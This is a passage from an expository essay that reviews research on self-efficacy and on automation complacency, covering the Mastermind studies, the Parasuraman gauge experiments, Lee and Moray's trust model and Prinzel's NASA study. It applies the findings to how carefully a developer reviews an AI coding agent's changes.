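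An experimenter can avoid the trap by changing people's self-efficacy directly. Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 undergraduates, which led to worse performance on the next game. In a second study, the researchers asked 104 undergraduates between games how well they thought they had assessed the earlier feedback. Higher self-efficacy led to overconfidence about this, and so to more logic errors, which are guesses that make poor use of the feedback a player already has.

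The logic errors in these studies are the closest parallel to code review, because the players had all the information they needed on the screen and had to think it through. Vancouver explained in *Response to Bandura* that self-efficacy probably made players feel they had considered the information more fully than they had. A developer can likewise miss a visible call to a deleted function because she feels she has taken in the whole file and doesn't go back to it.

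Students revising for exams, a setting that is all preparation, showed a similar result. In *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, Vancouver and Kendall (2006) followed 63 undergraduates through five exams. Beforehand, they asked the students about their motivation and measured self-efficacy by asking what grade they would get if they took the exam immediately. When a student's answer was one step higher, such as B+ instead of B, that student studied about 15 minutes less and, according to Beattie and colleagues, did a quarter of a grade worse. But students who were more confident than their classmates still did better, as in Mastermind.

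The next experiment separated the decision to start from the decision about how much effort to spend. Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008) gave undergraduates a computer game in which they "nailed boards" by clicking on squares that moved randomly around the screen. According to Beck and Schmidt's *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (2015), players had three minutes to nail as many boards as they could. Before each board, they learned its size and chose how long to allow for it, from zero seconds (skipping it) to ten.

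In *Self-efficacy and resource allocation*, participants were less confident about smaller boards and skipped them more often. But when they attempted a small board, they allowed more time for it than for a large one. Vancouver and colleagues concluded that self-efficacy makes people more likely to put effort towards a goal, but reduces how much effort they put in once they have accepted it.

The size of the board changed the difficulty of the task as well as the player's confidence, and small boards needed more time. Similarly, a developer may spend longer on a 900-line change than on a three-line one because it needs more work, regardless of her confidence. The researchers also tried to vary self-efficacy between players by changing the order of easy and hard practice boards. This accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in effort.

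Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014), in *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*, dealt with the problem by manipulating self-efficacy so that some participants had more of it than others doing the same kind of task. Participants looked for anagrams and got feedback so vague that they did not really know how well they were doing. Higher self-efficacy reduced their motivation on each task and the quality of their work. It also increased the number of tasks they took on, apparently because they spent less effort on each.

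This is the most worrying result for someone who manages reviewers. If it carries over, a boost in confidence would make the developer review more changes, but each one less well. Her counter would rise faster, so a manager who watched only the counter would think the boost had worked.

A survey of reviewers could also mislead the manager. Within each group in the anagram experiment, people with higher self-efficacy did better work, with correlations averaging 0.35, probably because the better solvers knew they were better. So a company's most confident reviewers may well be its best, but the manager couldn't infer from this what would happen if somebody raised their confidence further.

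### How well the negative effect has held up

Bandura and the psychologist Edwin Locke replied to the first Mastermind studies in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). On the theory, they argued that people close gaps between their performance and their goals, but also create them by setting themselves new challenges. Someone who finishes a marathon in four hours may then want to run one in three and a half. A confident reviewer could likewise decide after a good month to learn how race conditions work.

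They also cited nine meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of many others, as evidence that self-efficacy improves performance. They objected, too, that Mastermind depends on luck. Vancouver answered that some players were consistently better than others, which could not happen in a game of pure chance, and that the researchers had excluded any game a player solved on the first guess.

The argument about the meta-analyses is over whether confidence causes good performance or results from it. Vancouver holds that skilled people become confident because they perform well, so confidence and performance would go together even if confidence had no effect. When researchers statistically control for past performance, the relationship typically becomes negligible. Bandura replies that confidence helped to produce the past performance, so controlling for it removes part of the effect being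 studied. Vancouver accepts that this is logically possible. To get around the problem, he followed the same person over time, since a player's real ability changes little within a short session.

Bandura returned to the subject in 2012 and listed 20 faults he saw in Vancouver's studies. Vancouver replied that 15 of the claims were false or mostly false and the other five were "true, but trivial". One of these exchanges showed that some of the evidence is fragile. A reanalysis of the exam study with newer software raised the p-value for the effect of self-efficacy on grades from 0.046 to 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The estimated size of the effect did not change, and the effect on planned study time remained. Vancouver added that he had always expected the harm to performance to be weak, because it would affect only students who were badly wrong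 about their own ability and also relied heavily on that belief when deciding how long to study.

*A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) combined studies that followed people over time. Self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.23 with the same person's later performance. But people who practise a task tend to become both better at it and more confident about it, which produces a correlation even if neither affects the other. Once the researchers controlled for that steady trend, the correlation fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Past performance had a larger correlation with later self-efficacy, about 0.4.

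This is good evidence that success builds confidence, but it gives little support to the idea that confidence raises or lowers later performance much on average. We'd see an average near zero if confidence never mattered, or if it helped in some conditions and harmed in others.

Individual studies point in different directions. In *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006), Richard, Diefendorff and Martin reported no positive effect of self-efficacy in either of two studies, one of exam performance and one of a computerised learning task. In *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006), Yeo and Neal had people repeatedly practise an air traffic control task, which resembles reviewing in that people have to keep watching for trouble. Participants performed worse when their self-efficacy for the task was higher.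 Beattie and colleagues list later studies with negative, positive and null results.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Vain or able?* (2021) used 5,120 observations of American professional football teams and found that success harmed later performance, though monitoring and breaks offset the harm. The data contained no measure of confidence, so the researchers inferred it from the results. A team may also play worse after a win because its opponents prepare more carefully, or because the win was partly luck.

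### When people cannot tell how well they are doing

Whether confidence raises or lowers effort seems to depend partly on how clearly people can see their own performance. Schmidt and DeShon (2010) tested this in *The Moderating Effects of Performance Ambiguity*. Higher self-efficacy was followed by worse performance when performance was highly ambiguous, but by better performance when there was little ambiguity. They also found support for an explanation in which self-efficacy affects how well people think they are doing, which in turn affects how much effort they put in.

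Control theory offers a simple reason. A runner with a stopwatch can't easily overestimate his speed. Without one, he has to guess, and a runner who thinks highly of himself will probably guess too high. In the terms used above, b can grow larger when there is more ambiguity.

Code review is highly ambiguous work, because finding nothing can mean either that the change is sound or that the reading was careless. Of the two conditions Schmidt and DeShon compared, her situation is much closer to the one in which confidence went with worse performance. That is a reason to expect confidence to reduce her checking, but it is an inference from other tasks.

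Clear results may not prevent the problem either. Beattie and colleagues had 87 people drive ten laps of a simulated track after three practice laps. A leader board showed the fastest times, and drivers could win up to £50. Even with this incentive and a measure as clear as lap time, they drove worse after reporting higher self-efficacy.

In the same experiment, good laps raised self-efficacy for most drivers, but performance had no relationship with later self-efficacy among those who scored high on a measure of narcissism. Clear feedback would presumably do little to correct the confidence of a reviewer like that.

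The harm seems to come from confidence that exceeds ability. In *Miscalibration of self-efficacy and academic performance* (2018), students who underrated themselves did better on similar later tasks than students who were accurate or overconfident. Mild self-doubt may have made them work harder. But the study also found that high achievers tended to underrate themselves and low achievers to overrate themselves, so the students who underrated themselves may have done better because they were more able from the start.

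### A model of when a reviewer stops

A small model illustrates how confidence could either raise or lower effort. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to real reviewers.

The developer believes 10% of the agent's changes contain an error. She can run independent checks on a change, such as reading it through, writing a test or tracing where the data goes. She believes each check has a chance d of exposing an error if there is one, so d stands for her self-efficacy. A change with no error passes every check. She keeps checking until she finds an error, or until she thinks the chance that one remains is below 2%.

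Suppose she has run k checks and found nothing. Either the change is sound, which had a 90% chance at the start, or it contains an error that escaped every check, which had a chance of 0.1(1 − d)ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an error remains is

0.1(1 − d)ᵏ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − d)ᵏ].

The table shows when she stops for four values of d. The last column gives the actual chance that an error remains, assuming each check catches half of the errors regardless of what she believes.

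| Believed catch rate per check, d | Checks before she stops | Chance of an error, as she sees it | Real chance if the true rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 1.8% | Almost zero |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The more effective she thinks her checks are, the fewer she runs. If her true catch rate is 0.5 and she knows it, she runs three checks on each change and catches 17 or 18 of the 20 flawed changes in the batch. If she thinks the rate is 0.9 when it is still 0.5, she stops after one check and catches ten. She is equally conscientious in both cases, because she applies the same 2% standard and believes she has met it.

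Stopping early does no harm if the confidence is justified. A reviewer whose checks really catch 90% of errors can run one check per change and catch 18 of the 20, slightly more than the other reviewer catches with three times the work. The harm comes from the gap between the believed catch rate and the true one.

So far the model contains only the control-theory effect, in which the least confident reviewer checks the most. Real people don't run 17 checks on one change, so suppose the developer will run at most ten, and won't start if she thinks ten won't be enough. When she believes d is 0.1, she now runs none, and may approve the change unread or ask a colleague to deal with it. At 0.16 she thinks ten checks will be just enough, so she runs ten. From there the number falls as her confidence grows, and above about 0.82 she runs only one.

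A very doubtful reviewer whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore goes from no checks to eight, as Bandura would predict. But if a fairly confident reviewer's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9, she drops from three checks to one, as Powers would predict. The players who skipped the smallest boards and spent the most time on the small ones they did attempt followed much the same pattern. *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance* (Vancouver and Purl, 2017) also addresses both the positive and negative effects with a single formal model, so the two theories may be less opposed than their supporters' 15 years of argument suggests.

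An employer who gives every reviewer the same encouragement could then get opposite results from different people. A new hire who is close to giving up on encryption code might start checking it properly, while a colleague with ten years' experience might drop a check she still needs.

Doing less on each change can be the better choice when time is short. Beck and Schmidt expected the last few minutes on a task to add less than the first few, so effort saved on one task could do more good on another. In their study of people taking a mathematics test, the tendency to spend less time or effort when confident was clearest when time was scarce, and a moderate amount then gave the best overall score. In a second study, they manipulated self-efficacy and found that people used it to balance competing demands.

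Whether the developer is wrong to check each change less when she feels confident depends on what happens to the changes she doesn't reach. Suppose she has time for only 300 checks, her true catch rate is 0.5, and the company will release all 200 changes whatever she does. If she runs three checks on each of the first 100 changes, she catches about nine of the 20 flaws and never looks at the rest of the batch. If she runs two checks on each of 100 changes and one on each of the others, she catches between 12 and 13, so checking each change less could be sensible. But if the company holds back every change she hasn't reviewed, the first approach lets through one or two flaws and the second lets through seven or eight.

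The model overestimates how much repeated checking helps because it treats the reviewer's checks as independent. It assumes that if she misses an error on the first reading, she is just as likely to catch it on the second. But if she doesn't know what a race condition looks like, she will miss it on every reading. After three checks she would put the chance of an error at 1.4%, even though her checking hasn't reduced the chance of that kind of error at all.

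All of this assumes that she thinks 10% of the changes are flawed. If she trusts the agent more and thinks only 1.5% are flawed, her estimate is already below her 2% threshold when she opens the change. She therefore runs no checks, whether she believes each one would catch 10% or 90% of errors.

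## Why people check reliable automation less

A developer who trusts the agent that much is in a similar position to pilots, who have for decades monitored machines that rarely fail. Psychologists began to study how well people monitor such machines largely because of aviation accidents.

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed just after take-off from Detroit in August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. They had not gone through the taxi checklist that covers the flaps and slats, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Prinzel blames the accident partly on complacent reliance on automation. But one crash can't show whether the crew were counting on a warning or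 had forgotten the checklist. To study how people monitor a machine, researchers needed to control when it failed.

### The gauge experiment

The standard experiment comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the procedure.

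Each participant had three jobs in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one pointer shifted away from the middle, signalling a fault.

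Participants always steered and managed the fuel by hand, but a computer handled most of the gauge faults. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The pointer then jumped back to the middle and held still for a moment, but the fault went away even if the participant didn't respond correctly.

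Different people worked with different patterns of reliability:

| Automation | Faults it caught in each ten minutes | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Alternating every ten minutes | 14, then 9, and so on (or the reverse) | 2 or 7 |

In the 1992 report, 24 adults each did four half-hour sessions. They first practised all three jobs by hand for ten minutes, and the researchers told them how they had done. The researchers then told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would take over the gauges. They added that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

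People with constant automation did not differ significantly from people with alternating automation in the first ten minutes, but they did worse in every ten-minute block after that. After the fourth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80% of the computer's misses, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The 1993 paper, which reports two experiments with 40 people, describes detection as substantially worse with constant automation after about 20 minutes.

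Nor did the machine have to be very dependable. People whose computer missed seven faults in 16 did no better than people whose computer missed two, which surprised the researchers. What hurt detection in this experiment was that the automation kept behaving in the same way. The researchers had predicted this from an idea of Ellen Langer's, that people who form an early impression of something and keep meeting it in the same form stop reconsidering it. (The level of reliability can matter as well. May and colleagues found in 1993 that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the monitoring by hand.)

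For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automation without restoring the gauges to normal, so participants had to handle all 16 faults in each block themselves. The people who had worked with constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others.

The gauges in the earlier study were at the edge of the display, so perhaps people weren't looking there. In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved them to the centre. Over four sessions on two days, six people used automation with a constant reliability of 87.5% and six used automation whose reliability alternated. Monitoring was poor only when reliability was constant. The sample was very small, but the pattern matched the earlier one. Moving an agent's test results to the middle of a developer's screen might therefore do little to help her monitor them if she has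 other things to attend to.

### When monitoring is the only job

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, looked for the same effect a few years earlier and did not find it. Forty students spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which required constantly comparing numbers. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs, but it missed two dangerous pairs per student, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

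Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs it missed, and students without it caught 36. But when the aid first failed, students who had it took 28 seconds on average, while the others took 14. At the second failure the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap narrowed mostly because the unaided students had slowed down after nearly two hours of comparing altitudes, not because the aided students had become more alert.

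Thackray and Touchstone thought their students had stayed attentive because they saw themselves as the computer's backup, which the instructions had called an important part of the job. Both groups gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness. Parasuraman and his colleagues, according to Prinzel, suspected instead that the session was too short and that the students had too little else to do. They could test the second suspicion with their own gauges. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught the computer's misses very efficiently, and the pattern of the computer's reliability made no difference.

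That is good evidence that competing work matters, but the radar and gauge experiments also gave people different amounts of time to respond. A dangerous pair stayed on the radar screen for 90 seconds, so a student who took 28 seconds to respond still got credit. A gauge fault lasted only ten seconds, so some of the students who were slow at the radar might have missed one altogether. The radar experiment also had only two failures per student, so a moderate difference in detection could have gone unnoticed.

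A developer reviewing a code change has no ten-second limit, because the change stays on her screen until she decides what to do with it. But she often has other work. If she is writing her own code while three agents send her changes to approve, her situation is similar to the gauge task.

### Attention and uneventful experience

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of these experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency mainly by how people divide their attention. People can't attend fully to everything at once, and neglecting some tasks causes problems sooner than neglecting others. If a participant lets go of the joystick, the target drifts off immediately, but she can usually ignore the gauges without consequence because the computer is handling them.

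She learns this from experience. When she checks the gauges, she usually finds nothing that needs her attention, so she checks less often. Checking less usually has no bad result either, and each quiet stretch makes the next check seem less necessary. A failure with visible consequences would interrupt this pattern, but she sees fewer failures as she checks less.

The gauge task especially strengthened that loop, because a fault that someone missed disappeared after ten seconds with the green light still on. Suppose a participant's computer catches nine of 16 faults, and she notices two of the seven it misses. She knows of only 11 faults, so the computer seems 82% reliable when it is actually 56% reliable. A participant whose better computer catches 14 of 16, and who notices one of its two misses, would put it at 14 out of 15, or 93%. The two computers may therefore have seemed more alike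 to participants than they were. This might partly explain why the two groups did equally badly, though this is a guess.

The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. If the account is right, this is to be expected, because ordinary practice with a machine that usually works gives people more of the uneventful experience that made them look away. The same reasoning does not apply to practice that includes deliberate failures. Automation bias, where people follow wrong advice or assume all is well because the machine gives no warning, also affects experts, and according to the review, training and instructions don't prevent it. It can affect teams too, so a second reviewer who sees the same agent's explanation may miss what the first one missed.

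Managers can't reliably tell whether reviewers are checking less by asking how much they trust the agent. In slides for the National Academies, the psychologist Christopher Wickens advised against using trust in this way. People who trust automation more do tend to depend on it more, but the relationship is often weak. A developer can say in a survey that she doesn't trust the agent and then approve its next 30 changes because she is short of time.

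### Wrong advice and missing advice

In the gauge experiment, the computer failed by doing nothing. A coding agent more often fails by producing something wrong, and people seem to handle that kind of failure much worse.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of automation failure. Participants ran a simulated process control system and diagnosed its faults, some without help and others with a decision aid. The aid gave perfect advice for several trials, so that participants came to depend on it. Then, without warning, it either disappeared or gave a wrong answer.

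While the aid was right, people who had it were faster and more accurate and had a lower workload. When it disappeared, they took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which the researchers took as a sign of complacency. When it was wrong, accuracy fell far more, which they attributed to automation bias. Earlier comparisons of the two kinds of error were hard to interpret because participants had more reason to expect one than the other, but in this study both were unexpected.

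That surprise also limits the result to what people do the first time a trusted aid fails. It doesn't show how they behave once they know the aid can fail. On the radar task, too, the aid clearly slowed people only at its first failure.

If an agent stops halfway through a change, the developer can see that something is missing and will have to work it out herself. If it finishes the change and wrongly explains that the crash came from a full disk, she may well spend her time checking the disk, and so could put in as much effort as ever but look in the wrong place. Wickens and colleagues recommended that decision aids indicate when they are less confident, which should help when an aid's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong.

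### When looking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from missed failures. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that to call someone complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, and ought to look less often at whatever seldom needs attention. Even with the best possible schedule, she will miss things that happen between looks.

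The gauges make it fairly easy to see how far this argument goes. A fault lasts ten seconds, so a participant who glances at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least ten, will catch 10/T of the faults on average. Let n be the number of faults the computer leaves her in ten minutes, v the value of catching one, and k the cost of each glance in worse steering. Her net benefit over the 600 seconds is

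nv(10/T) − k(600/T) = 10(nv − 60k)/T.

If nv is greater than 60k, she should glance every ten seconds, which is as often as is useful, and she will catch every fault. If it is smaller, no glance is worthwhile and she should never look. Suppose that catching a fault is worth 20 glances. With seven faults to catch, she should glance every ten seconds. With two, she should ignore the gauges, and her hit rate of zero would reflect good judgement.

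The objection is right that a low hit rate proves nothing on its own, but it doesn't explain the pattern of results as easily. During its bad stretches, the alternating automation left people seven faults per block, as many as the constant 56.25% automation always did. People with the alternating automation caught more than 80%. No value of v makes both groups' behavior right, because if seven faults were worth watching for, the people with the constant low automation should have been catching them, and if not, the people with the alternating automation had no reason to watch either.

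(Someone who wants to defend the participants can still say that changing reliability is itself a reason to look, since only looking will reveal whether the computer is having a good or a bad stretch. The calculation leaves that out, and it also assumes that people know n.)

Performance on the other tasks is a second reason to doubt that people with constant automation were sensibly saving their attention for steering and fuel. If they were, they should have steered better or managed the fuel better. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either, and the 1997 replication found no sign of such a trade-off. This is also a problem for the attentional account, in which the manual tasks draw attention away from the gauges. Perhaps people were already steering about as well as they could, so the extra attention didn't help.

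In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that earlier data did not fit the complacency explanation. They modeled the best pattern of looking for this kind of flight simulation, which was the same at every level of reliability. Applied to the earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

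To settle the question, researchers would need to record where people look, for instance with an eye tracker, and compare that with how often they should look given the machine's real failure rate, the harm a miss does and the other work they have. Looking less than that would count as complacency, whether or not it led to a miss. (A person can also look straight at a gauge without taking it in. An eye tracker would count that as a look, so researchers would need some further test of what she noticed.)

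For the developer, the equivalent would be a log of the files she opened and the tests she ran, compared with how much she should have checked given the agent's error rate and the importance of the code. That standard would be much harder to work out than the schedule for four gauges, because few employers know how often their agent gets, say, encryption wrong, or how valuable an hour of their developer's attention would be on other work.

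### What these experiments imply about the counter

The researchers varied how the machine behaved, what kind of mistake it made and how much other work people had. They generally did not try to change people's confidence in their own monitoring. In the 1992 experiment, everyone got feedback on their practice, and both groups had been good at spotting gauge faults by hand. The two groups probably began with similar confidence, so the early feedback can't explain why one fell so far behind the other.

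Their confidence may have changed later. Participants saw a result only for the faults they caught, so a participant who caught two of seven could have believed there were only two. That might have made her more confident in herself, the machine or both. These experiments can't distinguish between those possibilities, although Prinzel later used the same simulation to study self-efficacy.

People can evidently start checking less without anyone raising their confidence in themselves, which complicates any test of the counter. Suppose the developer reads less carefully as the counter climbs to "140 of 200 reviewed". By then she has also reviewed 140 changes, most of them uneventful, and each may have increased her trust in the agent, so she might have become just as careless without the counter. A fair test would give a second group of developers the same 140 changes and the same other work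 but no counter, and would measure both groups' confidence in themselves and trust in the agent.

On the attentional account, the counter could also do harm without affecting either belief. It responds each time she finishes a change, much as the target on the screen responds to the joystick, while careful reading gets no response unless she finds something. If attention goes to whatever responds, the counter could draw hers towards finishing changes and away from reading them. Nobody varied a counter in the gauge experiments, so this is only a prediction, but the two-group test could check it by recording which files each developer opens.

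## Confidence in oneself and trust in the machine

The gauge experiments couldn't show whether people had become more confident in the computer or in themselves. When someone is able to do the job by hand, the two kinds of confidence can have opposite effects on whether they use the computer. The developer may well write a database query herself if she is sure she could write a better one than the agent, even though she trusts the agent as much as before.

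### Choosing between automatic and manual control

In 1992, Lee and Moray studied how operators choose between automatic and manual control in a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. They analysed what operators did when faults occurred, and proposed that operators compare their trust in the automatic controllers with their confidence in running the plant themselves. People tend to use the automation when their trust is greater, and to work by hand when their self-confidence is greater.

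A simplified form of the model is

Uₜ = φUₜ₋₁ + β(Tₜ − Sₜ) + b + εₜ.

Uₜ is how much an operator uses automatic control in period t, Tₜ is her trust in it, and Sₜ is her confidence in controlling the plant by hand. The term φUₜ₋₁ represents habit, the tendency to keep doing what one did in the previous period. The term b allows for some people liking automation more than others do, and εₜ covers everything else. Trust and self-confidence affect use only through the difference between them, so on a ten-point scale, an operator who rates both at 9 should use the automation as much as one who rates both at 3, other things being equal.

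How much a person trusts automation also depends partly on how much they trusted it before. Lee and Moray modelled trust this way, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Trust rises when the automation succeeds and falls when it fails, and a failure usually changes it more than a success does.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, reported that very few operators switched to automatic when disturbances interfered with manual control, even when carrying on by hand led to a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. Perhaps those who stayed in manual control blamed the disturbances rather than themselves, so their self-confidence never fell. But *Understanding Is Key* describes research with the plant in which people turned to the automation when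 they couldn't cope, even though it was unreliable. According to Prinzel, individuals in Lee and Moray's 1994 work differed a lot in how self-confidence and trust in the automation affected their choices.

### Confidence in doing the job and in checking it

The S in the model is confidence in doing the job by hand. For the developer, this would be her belief that she could write change 141 herself. Her self-efficacy as a reviewer is her belief that she could find the errors in the agent's version, and she can have either belief without the other. For example, she may be unable to write a video decoder but able to test one, or she may write excellent queries but be bad at finding errors in other people's.

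The model also predicts whether the operator or the machine does the work, but not how closely the operator watches after switching to automatic. U would be the same whether the operator then studied every dial or looked at none.

A more recent experiment found a similar pattern when people received advice from an AI. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted from short summaries of company calls whether a share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers randomly described the AI as either 51% or 80% accurate. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

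| Confidence in their own first answer | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 45% |
| High | 16% | 30% |

People followed the AI most when they doubted themselves and had reason to trust it, as Lee and Moray would expect. But the researchers only measured self-confidence, and did so as certainty about a single answer. People who stick to their own answer also haven't necessarily scrutinized the AI's. A developer who rejects the agent's code because she prefers her own approach may not have read it any more closely than a colleague who accepts it.

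### Self-efficacy in the gauge experiment

Prinzel's 2002 study for NASA is the closest link between Bandura's theory and the research on complacency, because it measured people's belief in their ability to monitor and then had them monitor the gauges. Prinzel expected people with low self-efficacy to trust the automation more and so miss more of its failures. The expected drawback of high self-efficacy was that people might refuse help when overloaded.

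Of the 30 participants, six had pilot certificates, 20 were working towards a private licence, and four had spent a lot of time on a flight simulator. For half an hour they watched pairs of white lines flash on a screen 30 times a minute, and pressed a key when the lines were two millimetres taller than usual, which happened once a minute. They also rated how confident they were in their ability to do this kind of monitoring, and Prinzel split them at the median into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group. The two groups had been about equally good at spotting the taller lines, and nobody had told them how well they had done.

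A week after the line task, participants began four half-hour sessions of steering, managing fuel and watching the gauges. The computer handled most of the gauge faults, and its reliability was either constant or alternating, as in the earlier experiments. This time they could also hand the steering to the computer when the work got hard.

Prinzel scored detection with a measure called A′, the average of the hit rate and the share of non-faults that drew no false alarm. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The high group averaged 0.89 and the low group 0.74. If neither group raised any false alarms, those scores would mean the high group caught 78% of the faults the computer missed and the low group 48%. Only the low group showed complacency, and only when the automation's reliability was constant. Its scores in that condition were significantly lower than those for any other combination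 of group and reliability.

When the workload was heavy, 87% of the low-confidence group handed over the steering, while nobody in the high-confidence group did. The confident participants therefore kept more of the work and rated it as more demanding, yet they monitored better overall. Performance on steering and fuel management doesn't seem to explain the better monitoring either, since the groups did not differ significantly on the study's measure of manual performance.

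(Handing over the steering may still have been sensible, since it frees attention for the gauges. Prinzel writes that the low group did better than the high group under heavy workload, but the results include no such comparison for detection.)

If confidence in one's monitoring generally made people careless, the high group should have done worse. But Prinzel measured self-efficacy and did not change it, so the confident participants may have differed in other ways, such as being better at doing three things at once, which the line task did not test. The result is also compatible with Vancouver's finding that more confident players did better at Mastermind, while each player did worse after a rise in confidence. Prinzel compared different people, whereas a progress display would change one person's confidence.

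The measure, A′, is also a problem because it can rise when people respond more readily, even if they are no better at telling faults from normal wavering. Suppose someone's ability to tell them apart stays at a d′ of 2. If she responds only when she is very sure, she might catch 31% of faults with almost no false alarms, for an A′ of 0.65. If she responds more readily, she might catch 69% with a false-alarm rate of 7%, for an A′ of 0.81. So the high group may have been readier to press the key rather than better at seeing faults, though they would still have caught more of them.

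The reported statistics are hard to believe, too. An F value compares the difference between groups with the variation among the people inside them. For the difference in A′ between the two groups, Prinzel reports an F of 247.82. With 15 people in each group, this would put the averages almost six standard deviations apart, whereas men and women differ in height by about two. It also implies that people's scores within each group had a standard deviation of less than 0.03. But if everyone spent half the time with each kind of automation, each person had only about 40 faults to catch, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.04. There is probably a mistake in the analysis or the write-up. (One of the F values for workload is larger still, at 1,120.90.)

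The report also gives two accounts of how people were placed in each group. In one, they rated their self-efficacy just after the line task, a week before the main experiment. In the other, they filled in the questionnaire about 12 weeks before Prinzel invited them to take part, and did the line task later. The timing matters because self-efficacy can change in 12 weeks.

The study's design does not test the effect of progress feedback. Participants rated themselves without knowing how they had done, so their confidence didn't come from being told that they had succeeded or improved. The study is modest evidence against the claim that confident people monitor less, but it doesn't show whether people monitor less after good news about their own performance.

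### Experiments that provided feedback

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, did vary feedback. Eighty students judged from the lengths of bars on a screen whether products were faulty. They worked first alone and then with an automated aid that recommended passing or rejecting each product. Half had an aid that was better than they were, with a d′ of 2.6 against about 1.8 for the students. The others had a worse one, with a d′ of 1.05. Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right and others did not.

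Feedback made almost no difference to confidence while the students worked alone, perhaps because everyone had already practised with feedback. Once they had an aid, feedback raised their confidence in their decisions but did not change their trust in the aid. Confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 5 with the good aid and from 3.0 to 3.3 with the poor one.

According to Lee and Moray's model, people who gain self-confidence while their trust stays the same should follow the machine less, but the students with feedback followed it more. With the good aid this helped, raising their d′ from 2.0 to 2.5. With the poor aid, d′ was 1.6 with or without feedback, lower than when they worked alone. Students' confidence in their unaided work didn't predict how much they later followed the aid, though those who trusted the aid more relied more on its advice to pass a product. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded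 that their results didn't support the idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence. They suggested that people treat the aid as a teammate and try to combine its judgement with their own, even when one of the two is clearly better.

The rise in confidence is hard to interpret because the researchers asked how confident students were in decisions they had made with the aid. A student who answered "very confident" might have been rating herself, the aid, or the two together.

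Even immediate feedback may not change people's self-confidence or their trust in the machine. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or more blue, with recommendations from an automated assistant. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to 50% for others. Participants learned the right answer after each trial. Their accuracy followed the assistant's reliability, which suggests that they relied on it throughout, but their trust and self-confidence did not. Those who started with the perfect assistant still trusted it more when it had become no better than chance. Holland and Neyedli suggested that feedback might have kept trust and self-confidence stable, but they had no comparison group without feedback.

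### Three kinds of confidence at work

In those experiments people mostly chose between two answers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with separate questions about doing a task and checking it. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. (The lead researcher, Hao-Ping Lee, is not the Lee of the pasteurisation plant study.) Participants described 936 tasks for which they had used AI and said whether they had thought critically during each. Checking a source, testing code, setting clear goals or rewriting a prompt would all count.

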